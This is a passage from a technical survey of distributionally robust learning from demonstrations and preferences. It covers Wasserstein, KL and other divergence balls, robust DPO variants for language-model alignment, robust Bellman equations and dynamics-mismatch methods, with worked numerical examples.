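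It is less clear that the ball caused the improvement, because it almost never contained the true dataset. The paper sets the radius to 0.2 without deriving it from the noise. The simulation added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both components of each recorded action. Summed over three agents and five rounds, this noise moves the dataset by more than 8 on average, in the same distance that defines the ball.

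The equivalence between the robust problem and the semi-infinite program also requires bounded noise, but the simulation drew its noise from a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded. This matters because, if actions can be arbitrarily large, the duality argument that gave MaxEnt IRL its penalty makes the worst-case slack equal to the recorded slack plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the longest price vector. The argument applies because the slack depends on the actions only through their cost, and moving an action by a distance $r$ changes its cost by at most $r\|\alpha_t\|$.

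In MaxEnt IRL, the corresponding penalty depends on the weights, so it changes which weights are best. Here it depends only on the prices, which the learner doesn't choose. The penalty is therefore the same for every candidate utility, and the robust problem has the same solutions as the ordinary one. The two methods can differ only because of limits on the actions or the parameters, or because they choose differently among utilities that fit equally well. With only five rounds of data, many utilities usually fit equally well. The paper doesn't test which of these explanations accounts for the lower worst-case error.

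Snow and Krishnamurthy state that in their 2025 simulations the robust method reduced the average error as well as the worst-case error.

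## What does a KL ball around the recorded behaviour protect against?

A KL ball protects the learner against a record that contains the right kinds of behaviour in the wrong proportions. The adversary in a Wasserstein ball can turn a recorded trip into a different one. In a KL ball every trip stays as the driver drove it, and the adversary can only count some trips more and others less. The ball contains every distribution $Q$ with

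$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{\hat P(\tau)}\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the recorded trajectories.

### The exponential dual

As with the Wasserstein ball, duality replaces the radius with a price $\lambda$, which the adversary now pays for each unit of divergence.

1. Multiply the recorded probability of each trajectory by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the learner's loss on it, and divide by $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Call the result $Q_\lambda$.
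2. For any distribution $Q$, substituting this definition gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)$.
3. The last divergence is zero when $Q=Q_\lambda$ and positive otherwise. The adversary's best reply is therefore $Q_\lambda$, and it is worth $\lambda\log Z$.
4. The adversary may spend up to $\varepsilon$ units of divergence, so add $\lambda\varepsilon$ and choose the price that makes the total smallest.

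The worst-case loss is then

$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The right side has one unknown and averages only over recorded trajectories.

Suppose a driver chooses between two lanes 100 times and takes the slower one, by mistake, 40 times. A learner that always takes the faster lane has a loss of 1 on each of those 40 trips and 0 on the rest, so its average loss is 0.40. A standard 95% confidence rule for 100 choices gives a KL radius of 3.84/200 = 0.0192. The optimal Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint is then about 2.54. The worst-case distribution gives each error a weight of 1.24 and each correct choice a weight of 0.84, which raises the error rate to 0.497.

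### Behaviour missing from the record

The adversary in a KL ball can only reweight recorded behaviour, so it can't propose behaviour that the record lacks. In the three-position example, suppose all 100 recorded trips went to the middle. A learner at the middle then has a worst-case loss of 0 in a KL ball of any radius. In a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, its worst-case loss is 0.1, because the adversary can send a tenth of the trips to an end.

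Sampling error alone can cause this failure. A driver who has a collision on 3% of trips has about a 5% chance of a clean record over 100 trips. If he does, no KL ball around that record contains his actual behaviour. For quantities that vary continuously, such as the gap to the car in front, no finite record includes every possible value, so a designer first has to sort the gaps into bins and decide how wide the bins should be.

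A larger radius doesn't help. With $n$ different recorded trajectories, a radius of $\log n$ (4.6 for $n = 100$) already admits every reweighting of them, including one that puts all the weight on the worst trajectory.

A KL ball is more useful when the record contains a rare and serious event. If 1 in 100 recorded trips ended in a collision, a radius of 0.0192 lets the adversary raise the collision rate from 1% to 3.5%, no matter how different a collision is from an ordinary trip.

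### Other divergences

KL is one of the f-divergences, which average a function $f$ of the ratio $Q/\hat P$ over the recorded distribution. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives KL, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence, and $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ gives total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one dual formula for the whole family. The formula has a second unknown besides the Lagrange multiplier on the divergence constraint but, like the KL dual, averages only over the nominal distribution.

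The same radius allows different amounts of change under different divergences. The table shows the worst-case rate of errors or collisions at a radius of 0.0192, with the χ² divergence halved so that it nearly equals KL for small changes.

| Set | 40 errors in 100 trips | 1 collision in 100 trips | No collisions in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 49.7% | 3.5% | 0% |
| χ² | 49.6% | 2.9% | 0% |
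| Total variation | 41.9% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

KL and χ² almost agree on common events but differ on rare ones, because χ² puts a larger penalty on multiplying a small probability several times over. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma et al., 2024) describes both as members of a family with parameter $k$, where KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1 and χ² is $k=2$. At a fixed radius, a larger $k$ gives a smaller ball and a less cautious learner. Total variation instead lets the adversary move 1.92% of the probability anywhere, including to a collision that never happened.

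When the radius is small, the χ² worst case is the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the standard deviation of the loss, or 0.40 + 0.096 in the lane example. Guarding against reweighting is therefore much like penalising variability in the loss. *DARC* (2026) uses this to choose among a language model's possible responses when raters disagree. Its χ² version scores a response by its average rating minus a penalty for disagreement, and its KL version uses the exponential formula.

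### Divergence sets over demonstrations

Few researchers have put a KL ball around demonstrations. In the closest work, which comes from robotics, the adversary reweights whole datasets instead of single trajectories, and the learner copies actions without inferring a reward.

*Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) studies how to mix demonstrations from many robots and scenes when training one policy. It divides the data into domains, such as one robot's dataset or one toy kitchen, and lets the adversary choose any mixture of them, so the set of allowed mixtures has no radius.

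An adversary that seeks the highest loss tends to put weight on the worst data. Hejna and colleagues replaced the actions in one domain with random numbers, so that no policy could learn to predict them. That domain got 94% of the weight under one method of scaling the actions, and 16% under another that gave both domains the same spread of actions. Their method, Re-Mix, therefore uses excess loss, meaning how much worse the policy does on a domain than a reference policy trained on an ordinary mixture. Noise is equally hard for both policies, so it no longer attracts weight. On real robot arms, policies trained with the resulting mixture did 38% better on average than those trained with uniform weights, and 32% better than those trained with weights that experts had chosen.

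*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) tested how much the reference policy matters. A small model was used to find the weights, and larger models were then trained on 9,500 real robot episodes. Compared with uniform weights, this raised average success from 68.4% to 76.2% and worst-domain success from 51.4% to 68.5%. Removing the reference policy lowered average success by 3.8% and worst-domain success by 14.3%.

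ProMix also gives the adversary a bonus proportional to the entropy of its weights, because without it the weights collapsed onto a few noisy domains. Entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from equal weights, so the bonus is equivalent to a penalty on that divergence with a fixed coefficient. ProMix's adversary is therefore the KL adversary from the dual, with an equal mixture as its reference.

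### Learning from comparisons

KL sets are more common in language model training, where people show what they want by comparing responses. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring a response depends on the difference between the two rewards. With a difference of 1, the person picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Fitting rewards to these labels is close to IRL, with the labeller in place of the demonstrator.

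In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to get a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's log-probability since training began as the response's reward, and adjusts the language model until these rewards predict the labels. The loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded label.

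A high loss therefore means that the model's prediction doesn't match the person's label. Either the model or the label could be wrong, but training against a worst-case set always treats the model as wrong.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) addresses wrong labels. Its method, Dr. DPO, reweights the recorded comparisons within a KL ball to make their labels as likely as possible. The paper calls the reweighted distribution a worst case, but it is close to the best case. In the paper's small example, a correctly labelled comparison has a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled one has a loss of 1.0. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, Dr. DPO gives almost all the weight to the correct one. Its loss is 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55 and a true worst case of 0.93.

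The optimistic direction suits their test, in which they randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. By default, they set the KL penalty weight to 1 instead of choosing a radius. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred response higher.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
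| 20% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain at 0% to mistakes already in the data. Random flips are the easiest mistakes for Dr. DPO to discount, because they conflict with the rest of the data. If most people mislabelled a type of response in the same way, the model would learn the mistake, and Dr. DPO would discount the labels of the few people who got it right.

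### Using the worst case for a shift in preferences

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep a model working for people whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Its uncertainty set covers the whole record of prompt, both responses and label. The KL version, KLDPO, follows the standard direction and gives more weight to comparisons with higher loss $\ell$. Each weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ plays the role of the multiplier $\lambda$. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, approximates the worst case by adding a penalty on how fast the loss changes as the input changes.

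In one experiment, a small model was trained on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated with rewards that shifted step by step towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the shift grew, while both robust versions stayed stable. The KL version could adapt because its training labels were drawn at random from a mixture, so some of them favoured anger. If every label had favoured fear, there would have been no anger labels to give more weight.

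They also tested general ability on a public leaderboard. On a 3-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.55 to 0.74, and WDPO raised it to 0.62. On an 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO raised it from 0.62 to 0.75 and raised the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24, but lowered a multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36 or less. They lacked the computing power to test WDPO at that size. The mathematics gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, since ordinary DPO scored 0.07 on a model an eighth of the size.

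Xu and colleagues set the temperature directly, between 0.005 and 0.1, so the radius is unknown and changes as the losses change during training. The choice of temperature has a large effect on the weights. A comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 1.6 times the weight at a temperature of 0.1, and about 22,000 times the weight at 0.005.

### What stochastic training costs

The dual is convenient because developers train large models by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each small batch of examples. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with the adversary's weights applied:

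1. Draw a batch and compute the loss on each example.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, and scale the weights to sum to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Update $\lambda$, if the aim is to hold the radius fixed.

The arithmetic adds little computation to training. Wu and colleagues needed one extra line of code for their version. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) keeps the radius and searches in every round for a single number, the best penalty weight on the KL divergence. Its adversary reweights short spans of text within the model's responses.

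The main drawback is that estimating the dual from batches is biased. The dual contains the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a batch's average is too low on average. With a batch of one, $\lambda\log e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is just $\ell$, and the robustness disappears. Liang and colleagues make the same point about robust reinforcement learning from single samples. In the lane example, with $\lambda = 2.54$, batches of two recover only about half of the amount by which $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ exceeds the average loss. Batches of 100 would recover nearly all of it. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the bias worse, because a few rare examples then dominate the average and most batches miss them.

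Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data, rather than four times as much. For the KL version, the bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would improve the rate.

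### How performance changes with the radius

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) used total variation sets for reward modelling, the reinforcement learning that follows it, and DPO, and tried a range of radii. In each batch, a solver finds the worst reweighting, which moves weight equal to the radius from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. They prove that the resulting bias is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for a batch of size $n$.

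They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher reward. The table shows the percentages for a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Radius | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 45.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
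| 0.2 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

The best average is only 0.6 points above ordinary training, and the standard errors are 0.4 and 0.5, so the overall gain could be chance. The gain in reasoning is larger, but it came with a loss on difficult chat. Mandal and colleagues used the benchmark itself to find that 0.2 was the best radius, which a developer facing an unknown shift couldn't do. Setting the radius too high has severe effects, since at 0.4 one comparison holds more than 40% of the weight in every batch.

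For DPO, larger radii also improved results on data like the training data, from 60.9% with ordinary training to 64.5% at a radius of 1.0. Trading ordinary performance for protection against a shift shouldn't produce this gain, so some of the benefit probably comes from the extra attention to hard examples. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance why robust training should help with reasoning.

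### Doubting only the label

Several newer methods keep the prompts and responses fixed and let the adversary change only the label. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but probably not about human preferences. It puts a χ² ball around the probability that people prefer one response to the other.

The limit on unrecorded behaviour applies here too. If the record holds one label per comparison and treats it as certain, the opposite label has probability zero, so neither a χ² nor a KL ball can introduce it. The method has an effect only if both labels have some probability, such as 70% and 30%.

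An adversary constrained by total variation or Wasserstein distance can reverse a label. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and Liu, 2026) applies total variation to rankings of several responses. The worst ranking puts the responses in ascending order of the model's current scores, so the adversary doesn't have to search all possible orders (40,320 for eight responses). In the paper's experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

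*TPO* (2026) uses a Wasserstein set for labels, and also sets over prompts and over the weights of different groups of people. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, whereas the robust version has a finite target margin that shrinks as the radius grows. If the adversary can flip a label with probability 0.1, the best margin is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and with probability 0.2 it is about 1.4.

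The radius in these methods is still largely a matter of judgement. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), which puts a KL set around the estimated probabilities for every pair of responses, leaves the choice to domain experts or users. Suppose they chose 0.0192, and the adversary used the whole radius on one pair where an estimated 40% of people prefer the first response. The adversary could raise that share to just under 50%, so the set would still rule out the possibility that most people prefer the first response.

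## What if the uncertainty lies in the dynamics instead of the choices?

Even a learner that knows exactly how the demonstrator behaves can infer the wrong reward if it has the wrong model of the world. Suppose a driver can save 10 minutes by crossing an icy bridge, but always takes a road with no risk. If the chance of a crash on the bridge is 1%, his choice implies that he considers a crash worse than losing 1,000 minutes. If the chance is 10%, it implies only that he considers a crash worse than losing 100 minutes.

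The difference matters when the learner meets a new shortcut that saves 5 minutes but has a 2% chance of a crash. If a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the expected loss from a crash is 20 minutes, so the learner should avoid the shortcut. If a crash is only as bad as losing 100 minutes, the expected loss is 2 minutes, so the learner should take it.

The learner can end up with the wrong probability in three ways. First, its world may differ from the demonstrator's. A driver with winter tyres might have a 1% risk of crashing, while the learner's car has summer tyres and a 10% risk. If the learner interprets the driver's choice using its own 10%, it underestimates how much he wants to avoid a crash. Second, the learner may have estimated the risk badly from a handful of crossings. Third, the demonstrator may wrongly believe that the bridge is ten times more dangerous than it is. The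 learner then needs the driver's mistaken figure to infer his reward, and the correct figure to drive well.

### The robust Bellman equation

An ambiguity set over transition probabilities protects a learner that doubts its own model. Ordinary planning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to. In the robust version, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities $p$ from a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each state and action:

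$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

Suppose a car must cross two bridges to reach a destination worth 10, and sliding off either bridge ends the trip with nothing. The learner estimates a 10% chance of sliding off each bridge, but the uncertainty set allows up to 20%. Ignoring discounting, the worst-case value is $0.8\times 10=8$ before the second bridge and $0.8\times 8=6.4$ before the first. Under the learner's own estimate, the value before the first bridge would be 8.1.

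### Rectangularity

The calculation works backwards one state at a time because the adversary's choice at one bridge doesn't limit its choice at the other, a property called rectangularity. In *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) credit Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with proving that rectangularity makes this backward calculation valid.

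Now suppose the driver knows that only one of the bridges can be icy. The true worst case is $0.8\times 0.9\times 10=7.2$, but the recursion still gives 6.4, because it lets the adversary ice both bridges. It can't use the driver's knowledge, because the value before the second bridge now depends on what the adversary did at the first. With 50 bridges of which up to 25 can be icy, there are more than 100 trillion ways to choose the 25. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, cite earlier work showing that problems with such coupled uncertainty sets are computationally hard in general, and therefore require independence between states. This makes the solution more conservative, because what the adversary does at one step doesn't limit what it can do at later steps.

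The equation above uses the stricter form of rectangularity, in which the adversary picks the probabilities for each action separately. In a looser form, called s-rectangularity, it picks them for all the actions in a state together, before the learner's action is drawn at random. Suppose a crosswind will hit one of the two lanes of a bridge, and a car in the windy lane never gets across. Under the stricter form, the wind hits whichever lane the learner chooses, so the value is 0. Under the looser form, the learner can toss a coin and get across half the time, for a value of 5. The maximum in the equation must therefore include random choices as well as single actions when the looser form is used.

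Yu and Xu study designers who know something about how likely different transition probabilities are, such as their mean. Their ambiguity set contains distributions over models, but they show that only the average model under each distribution affects the learner's expected reward. If the chance of sliding is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the learner can plan as if it were 10%. This reduces the problem to an ordinary robust one, which they solve in polynomial time under mild conditions.

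The reduction requires the adversary to choose again each time the learner returns to a state. If the car crosses the same bridge twice and the ice does not change, its chance of getting across both times is 82%, not the 81% calculated from the average chance of crossing. Yu and Xu consider fixed conditions more attractive statistically, but too hard to solve. If states are independent, the uncertainty set can take quite varied forms. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* covers sets that combine moments with a Wasserstein radius, and solves the resulting problems as a sequence of one-step convex problems.

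### Copying the demonstrator's bad luck

Chen and colleagues' game could train a learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's, but only with accurate models of both the learner's world and the demonstrator's. Viano and colleagues assume that the learner knows its own transition probabilities but not the demonstrator's. The learner sees how often the demonstrator visits each state and uses MaxEnt IRL to match those frequencies in its own world.

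They give a small example of how this goes wrong. One action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives a reward of −1 at every later step. In the demonstrator's world, the good action fails with some probability, say 10%, and leads to the bad state. In the learner's world it never fails. The demonstrator always picks the good action and reaches the good state on 90% of trips. To match that rate, the learner has to deliberately pick the bad action on 10% of trips. With $\gamma=0.9$, its expected return is 7.2, when it could have been 9.

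Their main theorem bounds this kind of loss. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two worlds' transition probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over next states and taking the worst state and action. Compared with a learner whose demonstrator shares its world, the learner loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d.$$

In the example $d=0.2$, so the bound is 18. This is also the largest possible difference between two policies in this world, so the bound rules nothing out. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, and the actual loss does grow in proportion to $d$. But the loss in their example is $1-\gamma$ times the bound, which is a tenth of it here and a hundredth when $\gamma=0.99$.

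If the two worlds swap places, the learner can't match the record. The demonstrator now reaches the good state on every trip, while the learner's good action fails 10% of the time. Viano and colleagues test whether a match exists by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution. The test doesn't require the policy's probabilities to be non-negative, so it wrongly indicates a match here. In the solution, the learner picks the good action 111% of the time and the bad one −11% of the time.

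### An opponent who sometimes takes the wheel

Their robust method trains the learner alongside an opponent. At each step the opponent takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and picks the worst available action. The training loop has three steps:

1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. Adjust the reward weights to bring those visits closer to the demonstrator's.
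3. Solve the game between learner and opponent for the new reward by dynamic programming, and repeat.

Only the learner's policy is deployed. In the example with $\alpha=0.9$, the opponent has control 10% of the time and always picks the bad action. The learner must then always pick the good action for their combined visits to match the record, so its policy loses nothing. If the opponent has control only 5% of the time, the learner picks the good action on about 95% of its own turns and loses 0.95, roughly half of what the ordinary method loses.

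The opponent represents an ambiguity set over dynamics, which contains every mixture of the learner's model, with weight $\alpha$, and any other model, with weight $1-\alpha$. Viano and colleagues equate this set with a ball of radius $2(1-\alpha)$ in the distance $d$. The two are equal when the learner's model is deterministic. When outcomes are random, the set is smaller than the ball, because a mixture can't remove an outcome that is possible under the learner's model. The opponent is also weaker than an adversary with full control of the dynamics, since it can only use the learner's actions.

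The general guarantee is weaker for the robust method than for ordinary MaxEnt IRL. It adds a term for the opponent's strength, which raises the bound in the example from 18 to 38, although the actual loss falls from 1.8 to 0. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this, and derive a better bound for the robust method only when the ordinary method can't match the record. So the evidence for the robust method comes mostly from the example and the experiments.

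In those experiments, the learner and the demonstrator moved around grids where each move had some chance of landing in a random cell, from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The ordinary method got steadily worse as the demonstrator's world became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. When the demonstrator's world had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The main charts show the best of four opponent strengths, so they overstate how well a user would do without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the strength to half of a rough estimate of $d$.

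Because the record contains only states, the learner also can't distinguish a demonstrator in its own world who picks the bad action on 10% of trips from one whose good action fails 10% of the time. The robust learner treats both as bad luck. It outperforms the first demonstrator if he was making mistakes, but misreads him if he wanted to reach the bad state.

### Reweighting the recorded states

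*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, May 2026) applies a worst case over dynamics to a behaviour foundation model, a network trained in advance on exploratory data without any particular task. A list of numbers called the task vector selects one of the many policies the network can produce. Learning from a few demonstrations means searching for a good task vector, which is much faster than training a policy from scratch.

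The adversary can change the transition probabilities after each state and action by up to $\varepsilon'$ in total variation, and these changes can add up. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar prove that the distribution of states the demonstrator visits can shift by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}$$

in total variation. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a 1% change in the dynamics moves at most 9% of the visits. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the limit is 99%, which is hardly a limit.

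The faster version of the method, RBFM-Light, uses this result to drop the dynamics from the problem. Its adversary moves weight from states where the learner imitates well to the state where it imitates worst, up to the limit. Some of these shifts could not come from any change in the dynamics, so the learner can be too cautious. RBFM-Heavy adds flow constraints, which require the reweighted transitions to be ones the demonstrator could make under some dynamics while keeping his policy.

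RBFM-Heavy also gives its adversary a single budget for all of the demonstrator's visits, so its uncertainty set isn't rectangular. The adversary's problem is still convex. Because the demonstrator's policy is fixed, his visits satisfy linear constraints under any dynamics, and the imitation loss is a weighted average over those visits. In ordinary robust planning, the learner's policy also affects the visits, so this argument no longer applies.

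In both versions, as with a KL ball, the adversary can't reach states that are missing from the demonstrations. RBFM-Light's worst case therefore covers every allowed change in the dynamics only if none of those changes leads to new states. This is a serious restriction in the experiments, which use four demonstrations per task.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar tested the method on twelve tasks with three simulated bodies, under changes such as heavier limbs, tilted gravity and weaker motors. Both versions, RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy, did better than the ordinary foundation model as the changes grew, and RBFM-Heavy usually did best. Finding a policy for one task took 1 minute with the ordinary model, 5 with RBFM-Light and 10 with RBFM-Heavy. Two robust methods that train separately for each task took 5 hours 23 minutes and 6 hours 10 minutes. These times leave out the foundation model's initial training,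 which also needs a lot of data. The methods showed no clear difference with 100,000 recorded transitions and a consistent one only with a million.

The comparison with the two slower methods also favours the foundation model because a pretrained foundation model generated the demonstrations. The radius, 0.8 for RBFM-Heavy, was the best of five values on a quadruped jumping task with changes in ground stiffness. Smaller radii gave higher scores in the original environment, but those scores dropped sharply once the ground changed.

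The method compares actions in its loss and doesn't infer a reward, so the learner copies what the demonstrator would do under the original dynamics. A person would probably walk differently on a slippery floor, though. Viano and colleagues give rewards only to states because the right action for a goal depends on the dynamics.

### Keeping the real system close to the model

A set over dynamics usually represents the possibilities the designer wants to guard against. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning: Layered Control Architecture for Certifiable Autonomy*, instead design a controller that keeps the real system inside a known set. Bashiri and colleagues' paper has the same main title but uses a different method.

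One layer learns from demonstrations in a model without disturbances. It copies the demonstrator's actions and how they would change if the state were slightly different, which stops small errors from growing. A second layer, which needs no training data, corrects for the difference between the model and the real system. It predicts the next state, treats any prediction error as the effect of forces missing from the model, and applies a smoothed correction to cancel them.

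The guarantee concerns the total imitation gap, which is the largest expected distance, at any time during the run, between the real system's state and the state the demonstrator would have reached in the model. The gap is at most

$$\rho_{\text{policy}}+\rho_{\text{dynamics}}.$$

The policy term shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$ with $n$ demonstrations. The dynamics term doesn't depend on $n$, so the limit on the gap can't fall below it, however many demonstrations there are. The dynamics term is also the radius of a Wasserstein ball that contains the real system's state at each moment. The ball is centred on the state the learned policy would reach in the model, and the designer can calculate its radius in advance.

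This requires strong assumptions. The designer must know how large the missing forces can be and how quickly the demonstrator's controller brings nearby trajectories together, and both policies must be smooth. The guarantee also assumes that the model is exact on the recorded trajectories, and it measures the gap only from the starting points in the training data. These conditions may be reasonable for a chemical plant or an aircraft, but they are hard to check for a person driving through traffic.

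The experiment used one simulated system with four state variables, 20 training trajectories and 100 test runs. The missing forces made the system unstable without the correcting layer, which kept the gap bounded.

### When the demonstrator has the wrong model

A driver who overestimates the danger of the bridge chooses sensibly given his mistaken beliefs. His error is a systematic bias, but it takes the form of a transition model, which the learner can try to estimate. An early attempt is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* by Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), who pointed out that a demonstrator's policy depends on both his reward and his beliefs about the dynamics, so his choices carry information about both.

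Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to large continuous problems. They look for the reward $R$ and the demonstrator's internal model $\hat P$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the MaxEnt policy that someone with reward $R$ would follow if he believed $\hat P$. The first term rewards explanations that fit his choices. The second rewards models that fit what actually happened, and $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the designer thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are.

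The driver's avoidance of the bridge shows only that his perceived chance of a crash, multiplied by the penalty he assigns to a crash, is more than 10 minutes. This fits either a high perceived risk or a large penalty, so the learner has to rely on $\lambda$ to distinguish them. Suppose a log of 100 crossings contains one crash. With $\lambda=0.5$, a belief in a 1% risk starts out about 35 times more plausible than a belief in a 10% risk. With $\lambda=0.001$, the two are almost equally plausible, and with $\lambda=10$, the higher belief is practically impossible. If the driver does believe in a 10% risk, a large $\lambda$ makes the learner overestimate how much he minds crashing.

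Wei and colleagues' main finding is that a large $\lambda$ makes the learner robust, even though nothing in the formula mentions a worst case:

1. The log-probability of an action equals the value of taking it minus the value of the state.
2. Added up along the demonstrator's trajectories, most of these values cancel. What remains is the reward he collected, minus the value of the starting state under $\hat P$, plus an error term for how badly $\hat P$ predicts the transitions he experienced.
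3. A large $\lambda$ forces $\hat P$ to fit those transitions, so the error term is negligible.
4. The total then rises as the value of the starting state falls. This value is what the learner expects to earn under $\hat P$, so among the models that fit the data, training favours those in which the learner does badly.

The worst case therefore applies wherever there are no data. If the log contains no crossings, $\hat P$ can make the bridge deadly, and the learner will stay off it. But the driver's choice is then consistent with a crash cost of just over 10 minutes. A learner that applied this cost to the new shortcut, with its 2% risk, would take it, so the reward learned alongside a robust policy can be unsafe to use elsewhere.

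The method also has a performance bound, in which the loss from copying actions imperfectly grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the loss from model errors grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as in Viano and colleagues' theorem. The model only has to be accurate on the demonstrator's data, provided the learner doesn't visit other situations much more often than the demonstrator does.

Wei and colleagues tested three values of $\lambda$ on a 5×5 grid with 100 demonstrations and compared them with a two-stage method that estimates the dynamics and then the reward. All of the true reward was in the goal cell. The table shows the share of the inferred reward that each method placed there, with rewards normalized to sum to one.

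| Method | Goal cell | Goal cell and its two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, $\lambda=10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 |

With a small $\lambda$, the estimated model also allowed impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. Wei and colleagues had predicted this kind of optimism, because a model in which the demonstrator's actions lead somewhere valuable explains those actions just as well as a higher reward does.

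They then tested the method on nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset, with 10 demonstrations each. Their two algorithms did better than the competing methods in six cases and nearly matched the best in two. In the ninth, where the dataset covered little of the demonstrator's behaviour, a two-stage method was clearly better, probably because the data left so much unobserved that planning for the worst case was too cautious. The more exact of their two algorithms usually beat the other but was less stable in training.

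All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated agents, and none was deliberately given a false model of the world. A large $\lambda$ was bound to do well on the grid, because it assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, and they nearly were. A harder test would use a demonstrator like the fearful driver, with a small $\lambda$ and some other way to tell his beliefs from his costs. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased people to future work.

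## How large should the set be, and what is then guaranteed?

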